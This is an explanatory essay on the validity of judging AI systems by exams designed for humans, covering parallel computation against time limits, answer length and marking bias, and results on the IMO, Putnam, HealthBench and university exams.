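# When exams built for humans are used to grade machine answers

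## What an exam score assumes about the person who sat it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often report how their systems perform on exams written for people, such as mathematics olympiads, bar exams for lawyers, licensing exams for doctors, and programming contests. These exams are appealing because experts have already written the questions and marking rules, and there are thousands of human results to compare with. But a mark only scores a set of answers. Readers usually want to know something further, such as whether the candidate is good at mathematics or would make a safe doctor, and drawing that conclusion from the mark requires an argument.

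Psychologists and testing bodies have worked on that argument for human candidates since at least the 1950s. AI evaluators came to it late. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and found recurring weaknesses, including in the tasks and scoring, that undermine the resulting claims.

### How a mark becomes a claim

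In a widely used account, the measurement theorist Michael Kane treats the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences and asks what evidence supports each one. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, apply this approach to professional exams. For example, a hypothetical medical graduate might answer 210 of an exam's 280 multiple-choice questions correctly, or 75%.

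The first inference is scoring, which goes from a candidate's answers to her mark. It holds if the answer key is right, if she sat the exam under the same conditions as everyone else, and if she had not seen the questions beforehand. Exams with essays or proofs replace the key with a marking scheme, a set of written rules for how many points each part of an answer earns or loses. For these exams, the inference also depends on whether two markers would give the same script the same mark.

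The next step is to generalise from these 280 questions to the much larger stock they were sampled from. On another day she would have met different questions. Testers write this as X = T + E, where X is the mark she got, T is the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the exam, and E is the difference due to luck with this version and this day. A longer exam with the same proportions of topics makes E smaller, but T still describes only how she does on exams.

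Extrapolation is the inference from T to how well she would diagnose and treat patients. Margolis and colleagues consider this much harder to support than the first two steps. A doctor can know the right answer on paper and do something else on the ward, and what happens to her patients also depends on her manner with them, on her colleagues and on whether the patients take their pills. Kane adds a fourth inference, from the claim to a decision such as granting a licence, which involves a pass mark and the consequences of setting it wrongly. The conclusion is justified only if all four inferences hold.

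The further a conclusion goes beyond what an exam tested, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It compares the conclusion that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook with the conclusion that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Anyone can check the first by giving the system the textbook questions. The second concerns something nobody can observe directly, and the olympiad marks alone provide only limited evidence for it.

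There is evidence that doctors' exam results carry over to patient care. Margolis and colleagues cite a study of heart-attack patients in which mortality was 19% lower among those treated by internists and cardiologists with board certification, a further and usually voluntary qualification with its own exam. In another study, internists with exam scores in the top quarter had 17% higher odds of giving diabetes care that followed the guidelines than those in the bottom quarter. These are correlations, and certified doctors may differ from uncertified ones in many ways besides the exam. For a first licence, researchers can't even measure the most important correlation, whether people who pass give better care than people who fail, because those who fail never practise.

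A licensing exam is better at identifying who isn't ready to practice than who is. A candidate who cannot handle a tidy case on paper will probably struggle with an untidy one in a clinic, but a candidate who passes may still struggle there. Licensing boards can accept this limitation because they also require a degree and supervised training.

### What the score is a measure of

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used "construct" to mean a quality that testers suppose people to have and that is thought to be reflected in their test performance. Mathematical reasoning and fitness to practise law are examples. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

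"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because a test of academic ambition might show the same correlation. To distinguish the two explanations, an investigator could check whether patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other groups, or whether the scores are related to career aims. Confidence that the test measures anxiety grows as its scores correlate with the things a theory of anxiety predicts and not with others.

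Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a score can fail to measure its construct. The test may leave out part of the construct, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. A driving test made up entirely of written questions about road signs would have this fault, however good the questions. Scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower the score of a pupil who knows the history but struggles to read an exam written in dense prose, or raise the scores of pupils who already know the passage in a reading test.

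Messick counted this variance as reliable. The poor reader will lose marks on every version of the history exam, so the loss is part of T, and averaging over repeat sittings will not remove it. It is not always obvious what counts as irrelevant. Messick noted that skill in explaining mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the target if the construct is the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards. Similarly, speed is irrelevant in a test of what a doctor knows but arguably part of the job in an emergency room.

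Messick held that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, and that scores depend on who is answering as well as on the questions. An interpretation that holds for one group of candidates therefore needs to be checked again for another. A test has measurement invariance when its questions relate to the construct in the same way in both groups.

### Four kinds of exam

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest to which each country may send up to six pupils. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. The answers are written proofs, and each earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. The problems should be new. Contestants work alone with pens, rulers and compasses, and may not bring in books, calculators or computers. A jury of national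 team leaders approves the marking schemes. The contestant's own leaders and a group of the host's coordinators assess each script independently, then meet to agree on the mark.

Law graduates in about forty American states and territories take the two-day Uniform Bar Exam. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, worth half of the total score; six thirty-minute essays, worth 30%; and two ninety-minute practical tasks, worth 20%. In each practical task, the candidate uses a file of documents to write something like a memo or a letter to a client. The exam is scored out of 400, and each state sets its own pass mark. Griggs, in *Bar Examination*, describes how plans for a new standardised test, the NextGen bar exam, have helped push several states towards licensing routes that do not rely solely on such a test.

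Medical licensing exams consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, several hundred of them over a day or more. In the United States, doctors take theirs in three steps at different stages of training. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a handful of diagnoses or next actions, one of which is correct. Candidates get no credit for the reasoning behind a choice. Margolis and colleagues say that many programmes elsewhere in professional testing have also moved from oral exams towards demanding multiple-choice questions, and that newer formats have not yet been shown to be better.

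In coding contests, contestants write a program and hand it in, and a computer marks it by running it on hidden test inputs, with limits on running time and memory. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve about a dozen problems. A program that fails a single hidden test earns nothing, but the team can fix it and hand in another. Each failed program adds twenty penalty minutes if the team eventually solves the problem. Some other contests, including the informatics olympiad for school pupils, give partial credit to programs that pass only some groups of tests. Here, an attempt means any complete answer that a contestant produces, and a submission means an attempt handed in for marking.

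### What examiners take for granted about the candidate

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, advises testers to focus on the most questionable assumptions in the chain. These seldom include assumptions about what kind of thing the candidate is, because human candidates give testers little reason to question them. The exams above rely heavily on eight such assumptions about the candidate.

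An exam score assumes that everyone had the same limited time. A contestant cannot split the work among copies of herself, so the time on the clock is a fair measure of how much thinking she could do. The limit can be a fault in a speeded test, where it lowers many people's marks, but it is roughly the same kind of fault for everybody. The International Mathematical Olympiad is strict about equal conditions and generally refuses requests for extra time, or for a computer to write on, if other contestants could benefit from the same thing.

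Writing is also slow, so a candidate with half an hour for an essay has to choose what to put in. Padding takes up minutes she could have spent on the next question. Markers can therefore infer something from what she included and, to some extent, from how much she wrote.

They also treat good writing as a sign of understanding. This is usually safe, because students learn to write like lawyers while they are learning the law. Some candidates bluff, and experienced markers learn to recognise them, but a candidate would need to know a fair amount of law to bluff convincingly through six essays on different subjects.

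A pupil who can do half of an olympiad problem tends to leave half a proof, perhaps a special case or a useful lemma and then a gap. Partial credit, meaning points for an incomplete or partly wrong answer, relies on this visible progress. The people who write the marking scheme can foresee the main routes to a solution and where pupils usually stop, and they can attach points to those places because the steps on the page are more or less the steps the pupil took.

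Candidates have some sense of what they do not know, though they are often overconfident. A person who has never heard of a legal rule generally notices this and either leaves the question blank (testers call this abstention) or writes a cautious answer. Examiners expect some guessing on multiple-choice papers and can calculate its expected effect on scores, since a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. Some people guess more readily than others, and Messick lists this readiness as a source of construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that are unrelated to what the exam is supposed to measure.

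People reading a score also usually assume that the candidate sat the exam once. But licensing exams let people who fail try again, and Margolis and colleagues point out that retakes raise the rate at which unqualified candidates pass. If a weak candidate has a 20% chance of passing on any one day, and the days are independent, her chance of passing at least once in three sittings is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Testing bodies have considered averaging the scores or counting only the latest. They could also set a higher pass mark for repeaters, though this may raise legal objections about equal treatment. Among human candidates, the problem is limited because each retake requires another fee and more preparation, so few people take the exam many times.

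Many results are comparisons, and these assume that the candidate belongs to the norm group, the people whose scores are used to calculate percentiles. IMO medals work in a similar way. Normally no more than half of the contestants get one, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so a gold medalist has placed near the top of a field of school pupils under about twenty, selected by their countries. The rank is informative for a pupil from that field because she has had roughly the same schooling as the others, so beating most of them reflects something particular to her.

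The last assumption, and the one extrapolation depends on most, is that people who are good at one part of a subject are usually good at the neighbouring parts. An exam can test only a sample of the subject, and examiners trust the sample because of this pattern. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes the psychological theory that supports this trust. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, narrow skills such as continuing a number sequence make up broad abilities such as reasoning. The broad abilities correlate with one another, and psychologists summarise this overlap in a single general factor.

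Even the modest conclusion in the olympiad example depends on this, probably more than Salaudeen and colleagues allow. They think that a solver of IMO problems can plausibly do textbook linear algebra because the problems often call for undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. Yet the contest's rules ask for problems from pre-university mathematics. The inference is a good bet for a human medallist because a teenager who can solve such problems has nearly always learned a lot of other mathematics, or could do so quickly. Freiesleben points out that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is a theory of human cognition. He would still start from it when testing language models, so that words like "reasoning" keep their usual meaning, but he accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a language model's other abilities than to a person's.

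## Time limits when the test-taker can run in parallel

Exam organisers can give an AI system the same time limit as a human candidate, such as four and a half hours, but a developer can set a thousand copies of the system to work at once. The time limit then no longer indicates how much thinking went into the answers.

### Speed tests and power tests

Testers distinguish two ideal types, the pure speed test and the pure power test. The questions on a speed test are so easy that every candidate would eventually get them all right, so the score is the number answered before time runs out. Adding pairs of single digits for two minutes is an example. On a power test, candidates have as much time as they can use and the questions get harder, so the score depends on how difficult a question each person can answer. Most real exams fall between the two, and a time limit can affect scores even when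 the exam's designers didn't intend it to.

To find out whether a time limit lowers marks, examiners can give a random half of the candidates extra time and see whether they score higher than the rest. The bar exam allows six hours for its 200 multiple-choice questions, or 108 seconds each, so a slow reader will probably lose marks. The IMO allows an average of ninety minutes per problem, which makes it much closer to a power test, though not a pure one. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a report by the maker of a coding tool, gives the median mark in the 2026 contest as seven out of seven on the first problem of each day and zero on the last. Problems usually get harder through the day, so a zero on the last might mean that a contestant couldn't solve it, or that she spent three hours on the one before.

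Time limits are useful to examiners even when they have no interest in speed. Nobody at the olympiad can work for more than nine hours over the two days, so marks depend little on who was willing to work longest. The limit also rewards a fluent method. A pupil who sees that a standard substitution will settle an inequality may finish in twenty minutes, while another works through cases all morning and has no time left for the other problems. Time limits restrict checking as well. With fifteen minutes left, a contestant has to choose between rereading her proof and writing up part of a solution to another problem, so a script without gaps is evidence that she can be careful under pressure.

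### Hours multiplied by copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that one copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second and that a million tokens cost $10. In one olympiad session of 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds, the copy can write 810,000 tokens, for $8.10. A developer who starts 1,000 copies together gets 810 million tokens for $8,100. The wall-clock time, meaning the time from start to finish however many copies are running, is 4.5 hours in both cases. As a formula,

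total computation = number of copies × running time of each copy × computation per second,

and the exam clock restricts only the running time.

A thousand draft proofs are of little use unless the system can pick out a good one or combine them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes how MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, selected proofs for the 2025 olympiad. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons over five rounds. The drafts can be written in parallel, as can the comparisons within each round, so the process can take about as long as writing one proof and making five comparisons. Epoch AI estimates that the procedure multiplied the computation by between ten and a hundred, and MathArena's staff thought it improved the results significantly. MathArena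 collected four such answers per problem from each model, so each model wrote 128 draft proofs per problem.

If each of 32 drafts independently has a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. The real gain is smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the model still has to pick out the correct draft. Even so, a pupil with a 10% chance of solving a problem has no comparable way to improve her odds. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl compares the method to several students working separately and then meeting to choose one solution to hand in. She expects human scores would also rise if the rules allowed this.

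A time limit still restricts how long a single line of thought can be. If the tenth idea in a proof depends on the ninth, extra copies can't start on the tenth early. In the example above, no line of thought can exceed 810,000 tokens in a session, however many copies the developer runs. But faster chips raise that token limit, and a system can sometimes avoid it by dividing a proof into lemmas and working on them in parallel.

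The Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, gives students three hours for six problems in the morning and three hours for six more in the afternoon. In December 2025 the company Axiom Math entered the problems into AxiomProver, a system of many cooperating agents. The system writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor supplied the problems after each part of the exam had begun. AxiomProver had solved eight of the twelve problems when the exam ended, and it solved the other four over the following days.

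Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists times of 110, 185 and 165 minutes for the first three problems, all of which the system solved before the exam ended. These times total 460 minutes, but the students' whole exam lasted 360, so the system must have worked on several problems at once. The second problem alone took five minutes longer than the entire morning session. The three solutions used about 21 million tokens in total, which a single copy of the system writing 50 tokens a second would need almost five days to produce.

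### The olympiad results of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its translation, while the other three solved problems took up to three days. Under the pupils' time limit, the systems would therefore still have earned the seven points for geometry, but the company did not say how many of the other 21 points they would have earned.

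AlphaProof used some of that time to learn. It generated variations of the contest problem, proved or disproved them, and trained itself on the results until it could prove the original. Contestants also try out special cases before attacking a problem, but they have to stop after a few hours. But AlphaProof also solved the hardest problem on the paper, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Nearly all the others would probably have failed even with a few more hours.

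A year later, Google DeepMind reported 35 points, for complete solutions to five of the six problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the system worked from the official wording, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. They also say it used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. They do not say how many solutions it explored or what the run cost. The system also had a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems, and its instructions included general tips for olympiad problems.

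OpenAI reported the same score in the same summer. Its experimental model worked for two sessions of 4.5 hours without the internet or mathematical software, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Sheryl Hsu, a team member, said in that interview that they had lengthened the model's thinking on such problems from minutes to hours, with "surprising gains". This was in effect the testers' extra-time experiment, and it showed that the shorter limits had held back the model's performance. Hsu didn't address how far its score would have kept rising beyond 4.5 hours.

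In SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power either company had used. It is therefore hard to say how much of the progress since 2024 came from greater efficiency. Google DeepMind's elapsed time fell from as much as three days to 4.5 hours. Its total computation might have fallen even further, or the company might have reduced the time by running more copies in parallel.

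The extra seven points are not a clean measure of progress either. Epoch AI notes that all five problems solved in 2025 were much easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved. They rated between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, while AlphaProof's rated 40. Epoch AI was more impressed by the reliability of the new systems, which could submit only one answer per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. That reliability is a real achievement of the whole system of writers and checkers, but it differs from a pupil's clean script. If a system can check its drafts in parallel, checking doesn't take time away from writing, as it does for a pupil.

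Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Only seven of that year's 666 contestants matched them. The news agency AFP, in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026), reports that companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit within a "specified time limit", but does not give its length. Huawei entered a system built for the contest that could call on programs for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing, according to the Chinese trade-press report *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026). Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in its family, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). A light model needs less computation for each token,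 but it is hard to judge the total without knowing how many tokens it wrote.

Models already on sale did about as well. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the six 2026 problems to four systems and said that each scored 42. Cline tested eight models and published prices. The best run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and cost $3.23. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $5.13 and scored 35, seven points less than Das reported for the same model. The cheapest gold-medal score was DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30, one point above the cutoff, for 12 cents.

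Those prices leave out part of the cost. Cline ran every model several times, took the best score on each problem, and counted only the cost of the best run. Other AI models marked the answers. If DeepSeek V4 Flash needed ten tries to get its 30 points, and each cost the same, the total was $1.20. That is still very cheap, and Cline's broader point that a gold-medal score no longer requires a large budget seems right. But the score was only one point above the gold-medal cutoff, so a single ordinary attempt could easily have missed it.

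### Choosing a fair limit

OpenAI's Alexander Wei said his team had tested its model "under the same rules as human contestants", SpaceDaily reported. There is a reasonable case for judging fairness by elapsed time, because organisers can enforce a deadline without inspecting anybody's computers. Users also care how long they have to wait, and they benefit if a system can usefully divide a problem among its copies. A test that forbade this would measure something other than what people will use.

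A result achieved under the pupils' time limit supports the claim that a particular system, with the resources its owner gave it, can produce solutions of this standard in 4.5 hours. A hospital or an engineering firm with a deadline might want to know whether a system can do the same for its own kind of problem. The result doesn't support the claim that the system reasons as efficiently as a pupil with the same mark, or that another user could get the same result with an ordinary subscription.

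Riehl's comparison with a group of students suggests a different standard, in which both sides get the same total resources. This requires a unit for measuring resources, and each of the obvious ones has problems.

Energy has the advantage of applying to both people and machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 0.18 kilowatt-hours during the nine hours of an olympiad. A server with eight AI chips may draw about 10 kilowatts, or 90 kilowatt-hours over the same nine hours, as much as 500 brains would use. However, a server usually handles requests from many users at once, so it isn't obvious how much of its electricity to attribute to the olympiad.

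Giving the human and the machine equal budgets in money may now favour the machine. At a notional wage of $20 an hour, a contestant's nine hours are worth $180, enough for 55 runs like the $3.23 one that scored 42 in Cline's test. By mid-2026, equal spending could therefore have given a public model dozens of extra tries. People who ask for equal budgets often assume that the machine has been spending more than the human, which may well have been true of the secret runs of 2025. Prices also depend on what a company chooses to charge, so they are an imperfect guide to the resources used to produce an answer.

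Developers usually have exact token counts, but the amount of computation per token varies between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 13 billion of them for each token. A model that used ten times as many would do roughly ten times the arithmetic per token. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard based on problems from the informatics olympiad. Gemini used 8.22 million tokens per test and GPT-6 Astra about 0.96 million, yet Gemini was faster (24 minutes against 32) and cheaper ($5.31 against $6.50). A limit of one million tokens would have ruled out Gemini's run, and a limit of $6 would have ruled out GPT-6 Astra's.

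None of these budgets includes preparation. Google DeepMind notes that some contestants train for thousands of hours, while AlphaProof worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the contest. Anyone who wants to equalise effort has to decide whether to count preparation, and I know of no sensible way to compare years of olympiad training with a few weeks of computation.

A fixed budget is more useful for comparing machines with one another. If a developer's new model scores 35 for $5 and last year's scored 20 for the same amount, users can get more for their money. A token limit works for two versions of a model that do similar amounts of computation per token. A series of scores at different limits is better still, because a single score may not show how much more money or computation the last few points took. Axiom Math's two Putnam results are a small example, with eight problems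 solved by the end of the exam and twelve some days later.

Others would say that time limits don't matter, because a proof is valid however long it took. For open research problems, that seems right. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, spending less than $2,000 on each. If the claim is only that these problems now have solutions, the proofs are enough evidence, and would be even if the model had run for six months.

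The claim that the model can solve such problems for $2,000 is harder to assess because, as Willison points out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If there were ninety failures at the full $2,000 apiece, the cost per solution would be up to $20,000.

An olympiad jury has solutions to all six problems before the contest begins, so, unlike in research, nobody needs a machine to find out whether the statements are true. A new solution is interesting mainly for what it shows about whoever produced it, so it matters a good deal whether one copy of a model worked for an afternoon or a thousand copies worked for three days.

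## How the length and style of an answer affect the marker

A time limit restricts how much candidates write as well as how long they think. Someone who writes 20 words a minute can produce at most 600 words in a half-hour bar exam essay, and fewer if she stops to plan. Paper exams therefore rarely need a word limit. At the speed and price assumed in the last section, a language model produces 600 words in 16 seconds for less than a cent. Without a word limit, it can mention everything that might be relevant.

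### When every issue earns a point

Law examiners often invent a dispute with several legal issues hidden in it, and give a point for each issue that a candidate spots and handles correctly. Suppose a marking scheme lists ten issues. A student has time for six and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, so she can expect 5.4 points. A machine makes 30 observations, nine of which match the scheme, and scores 9 points. It loses no points for the other 21, whether they are wrong or irrelevant.

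The machine did find more of the issues, and its 9 is a fair measure of that. But the student also had to choose which issues to cover in her half hour, and making such choices is a large part of what lawyers do. A client who received the machine's answer would still have to work out which nine of the thirty observations mattered. The scheme gives no points for selection, and it doesn't need to with human candidates because the time limit forces them to select. When the scheme is applied to the machine, it leaves out part of the skill it is meant to measure, a fault Messick called construct underrepresentation.

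An examiner could deduct 0.25 points for every observation that isn't on the scheme. The machine then loses 5.25 points and falls to 3.75, while the student, who gets 0.6 of an issue wrong on average, falls only to 5.25 and moves ahead. At a deduction of 0.1 points the machine still wins, by 6.9 to 5.34, and the two tie at about 0.18. The order therefore depends on the size of the deduction, and there is no basis in contract law for choosing it.

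It also matters whether the candidate knew about the deduction, because an unannounced deduction partly tests whether the candidate guessed the rules. If the instructions had mentioned the deduction, the machine might have cut its list to twelve observations without losing any of the nine good ones, and scored 8.25. If the machine couldn't tell which ones to cut, its low mark would reveal a real weakness in selection.

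Longer essays tend to get higher marks in timed human exams too. In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at sample essays from the SAT, an American college admissions test that then gave candidates 25 minutes for an essay. He found that an essay's length predicted its mark very well. Markers may reward length itself, but pupils who have more to say, or who write more easily, will also fill more pages in 25 minutes. Length is therefore some evidence of ability among people with the same time limit. It is much weaker evidence about a model, because a user can get an answer twice as long by asking for one.

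Some human exams limit length. The United States Ersatz Math Olympiad, or USEMO, is a contest for school pupils with the same format as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its rules of October 2025 suggest at most 15 handwritten pages per problem. Graders will accept a longer solution but may not read all of it. They may deduct points for false statements, so the rules advise contestants to cross out any passage they don't want marked. Graders may also deduct points for a poorly written explanation.

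The organisers expect most solutions to be much shorter than 15 pages, so the page limit mainly protects the graders' time. The rule about false statements probably has more effect on what contestants hand in. A pupil who has tried three approaches has to choose which one to submit, and leaving in a failed one could lose her points. An AI system under the same rule would have to make the same choice, so its developer couldn't submit everything it wrote and leave the grader to find the good part.

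### Length and negative points in medical benchmarks

Medical benchmarks provide better evidence about length because their developers have directly measured its effect on machine answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. With the help of 262 doctors, the company wrote about 48,000 marking criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, its marking agreed with doctors' marking about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

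Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available, with a minimum of zero. For example, an answer might earn 8 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 5 for explaining why, and 2 for asking about allergies, but lose 6 for recommending a dangerous dose. A short answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 13/15, or 87%. A longer one that also asks about allergies scores 100%, but if it recommends a dangerous dose as well, its score falls to 9/15, or 60%.

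Negative points therefore discourage only the bad additions that the criteria cover. The longer answer could also include five paragraphs about diet and sleep and still score 100%, as long as no criterion mentioned them. In the law example, all 21 extra observations lost points because the examiner deducted points for anything off the list, a general rule that HealthBench doesn't have.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that HealthBench can reward longer answers. Extra length may add useful information, the company says, but it also gives an answer more chances to meet positive criteria, so developers could raise scores without making answers more useful. OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 (about 330 English words), and a shorter answer gains points at the same rate. The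 adjustment reverses some rankings.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score in the table and the lowest adjusted one. The adjusted scores suggest almost no change in how well OpenAI's models answered health questions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the unadjusted scores suggest that they became worse.

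The results are clearer on HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of tasks for clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol's unadjusted score is 64.1, compared with 51.0 for GPT-5, and its answers are about 400 characters shorter, so the improvement is evident without adjusting for length.

In other cases the size of the length penalty determines the conclusion. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes extra medical training for several open models. One of them, Apertus-70B-Instruct, improved from 39.4 to 49.3 on HealthBench, but its average answer also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. A penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters shrinks the gain to 4.6 points, although that is OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional. At its HealthBench rate of 2.99, the gain would disappear, with scores of about 31.9 before training and 31.0 after.

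A penalty can also be too harsh, because some of the extra length is useful content. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made up of several AI agents, breaks down its HealthBench Professional scores by length. Answers of under 2,000 characters did worst, averaging 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they left out facts that the criteria required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers then told the system to cut filler but never drug doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789 and the score improved, although the benefit depended on the grader. The machine in the law example similarly cuts its list to twelve once it is given the rule. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't tell its models about the penalty.

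*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers to the same medical question, as marked by language models, which makes it less likely that the effect of length comes from some questions needing longer answers. It also controls for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared in the list. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long tended to score 0.59 points higher on the marking scheme and to rank 1.31 places better. On a set of longer conversations, the gain was between 0.68 and 1.23 points. These are correlations, and the longer answers may well have contained more good advice.

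*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a newer benchmark in which any answer with a safety-critical error scores zero. The answer with the dangerous dose would get zero instead of the 60% it got under HealthBench's rule. Padding is therefore risky, because every additional recommendation is another chance to make a disqualifying mistake. The benchmark also adjusts for length. Its neutral length for standardised cases is 1,151 characters, the median for the ten models tested and a little over half of OpenAI's 2,000.

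Neither figure comes from a limit that people work under, so comparisons with doctors are difficult. The Decoder reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's models were outscoring doctors who wrote their answers without AI help. This is a fair measure of which answers cover more of what doctors think they should. It is weaker evidence of who gives better advice, because a doctor who types four sentences has usually left things out on purpose or to save time, and the criteria score those omissions the same as ignorance.

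### AI scripts among students' scripts

As the first section described, markers take clear, well-organised writing as a sign of understanding, and with human candidates they are usually right. The sign is less reliable the more often people who don't understand also write well. Suppose half of a pile of proofs are correct, and 80% of the correct ones read smoothly but only 30% of the wrong ones do. A smooth proof is then correct with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If a machine writes every proof smoothly, right or wrong, the marker learns nothing from the style and the probability stays at 50%.

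Several universities have marked AI scripts alongside their students' work. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest early experiment. The researchers submitted 63 sets of GPT-4 answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading, alongside 1,134 from students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, flagged about four of the AI submissions and missed the other 94%. On average, the AI submissions scored half a grade boundary higher than the students', or roughly five marks out of a hundred, since most British degree classes are ten marks wide.

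Length can't explain much of that advantage. The exams limited students to 200 words for a short answer and 1,500 for an essay, and the experimenters aimed for the same lengths. GPT-4 wrote too much when asked for 200 words and too little when asked for 1,500, so they asked for 160 and 2,000 instead. They changed almost nothing else in the answers.

However, the comparison is imperfect because the students took these exams at home, with books and the internet, and some may have used AI themselves. The result is good evidence that GPT-4's answers could pass as ordinary student work in that department, and that the department's markers thought they were better than average. It can't show how much of the higher mark was for the psychology in the answers and how much was for their tidy presentation.

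Blind marking is the usual remedy for bias, and it kept the Reading markers from treating an answer more harshly or more generously because a machine wrote it. But it leaves in place the usual assumptions about human writers. If a marker believes that a student wrote a script, and the script states a theory correctly and confidently, she will assume that the student could explain the theory in a seminar.

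Law professors at the University of Maryland have graded successive OpenAI models on their final exams, using the same curve as for their students. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have received grades between D and B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). Three semesters later, o3 got three A+s and no grade below a B. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 received eight grades in spring 2026, including two A+s, with none below a B+. The professors saw no clear improvement over o3, though they noted that eight exams are a small sample.

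o3's worst grade is informative about style. It came in administrative law, where the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent on how far judges should defer to government agencies, after o3's training data ended. The professors noticed and marked it down, so good prose did not hide the mistake. Still, a B is a respectable grade for an answer that didn't know about the biggest recent change in the subject. A student who had missed it would probably have missed a good many lectures as well, whereas o3 had only missed some recent news.

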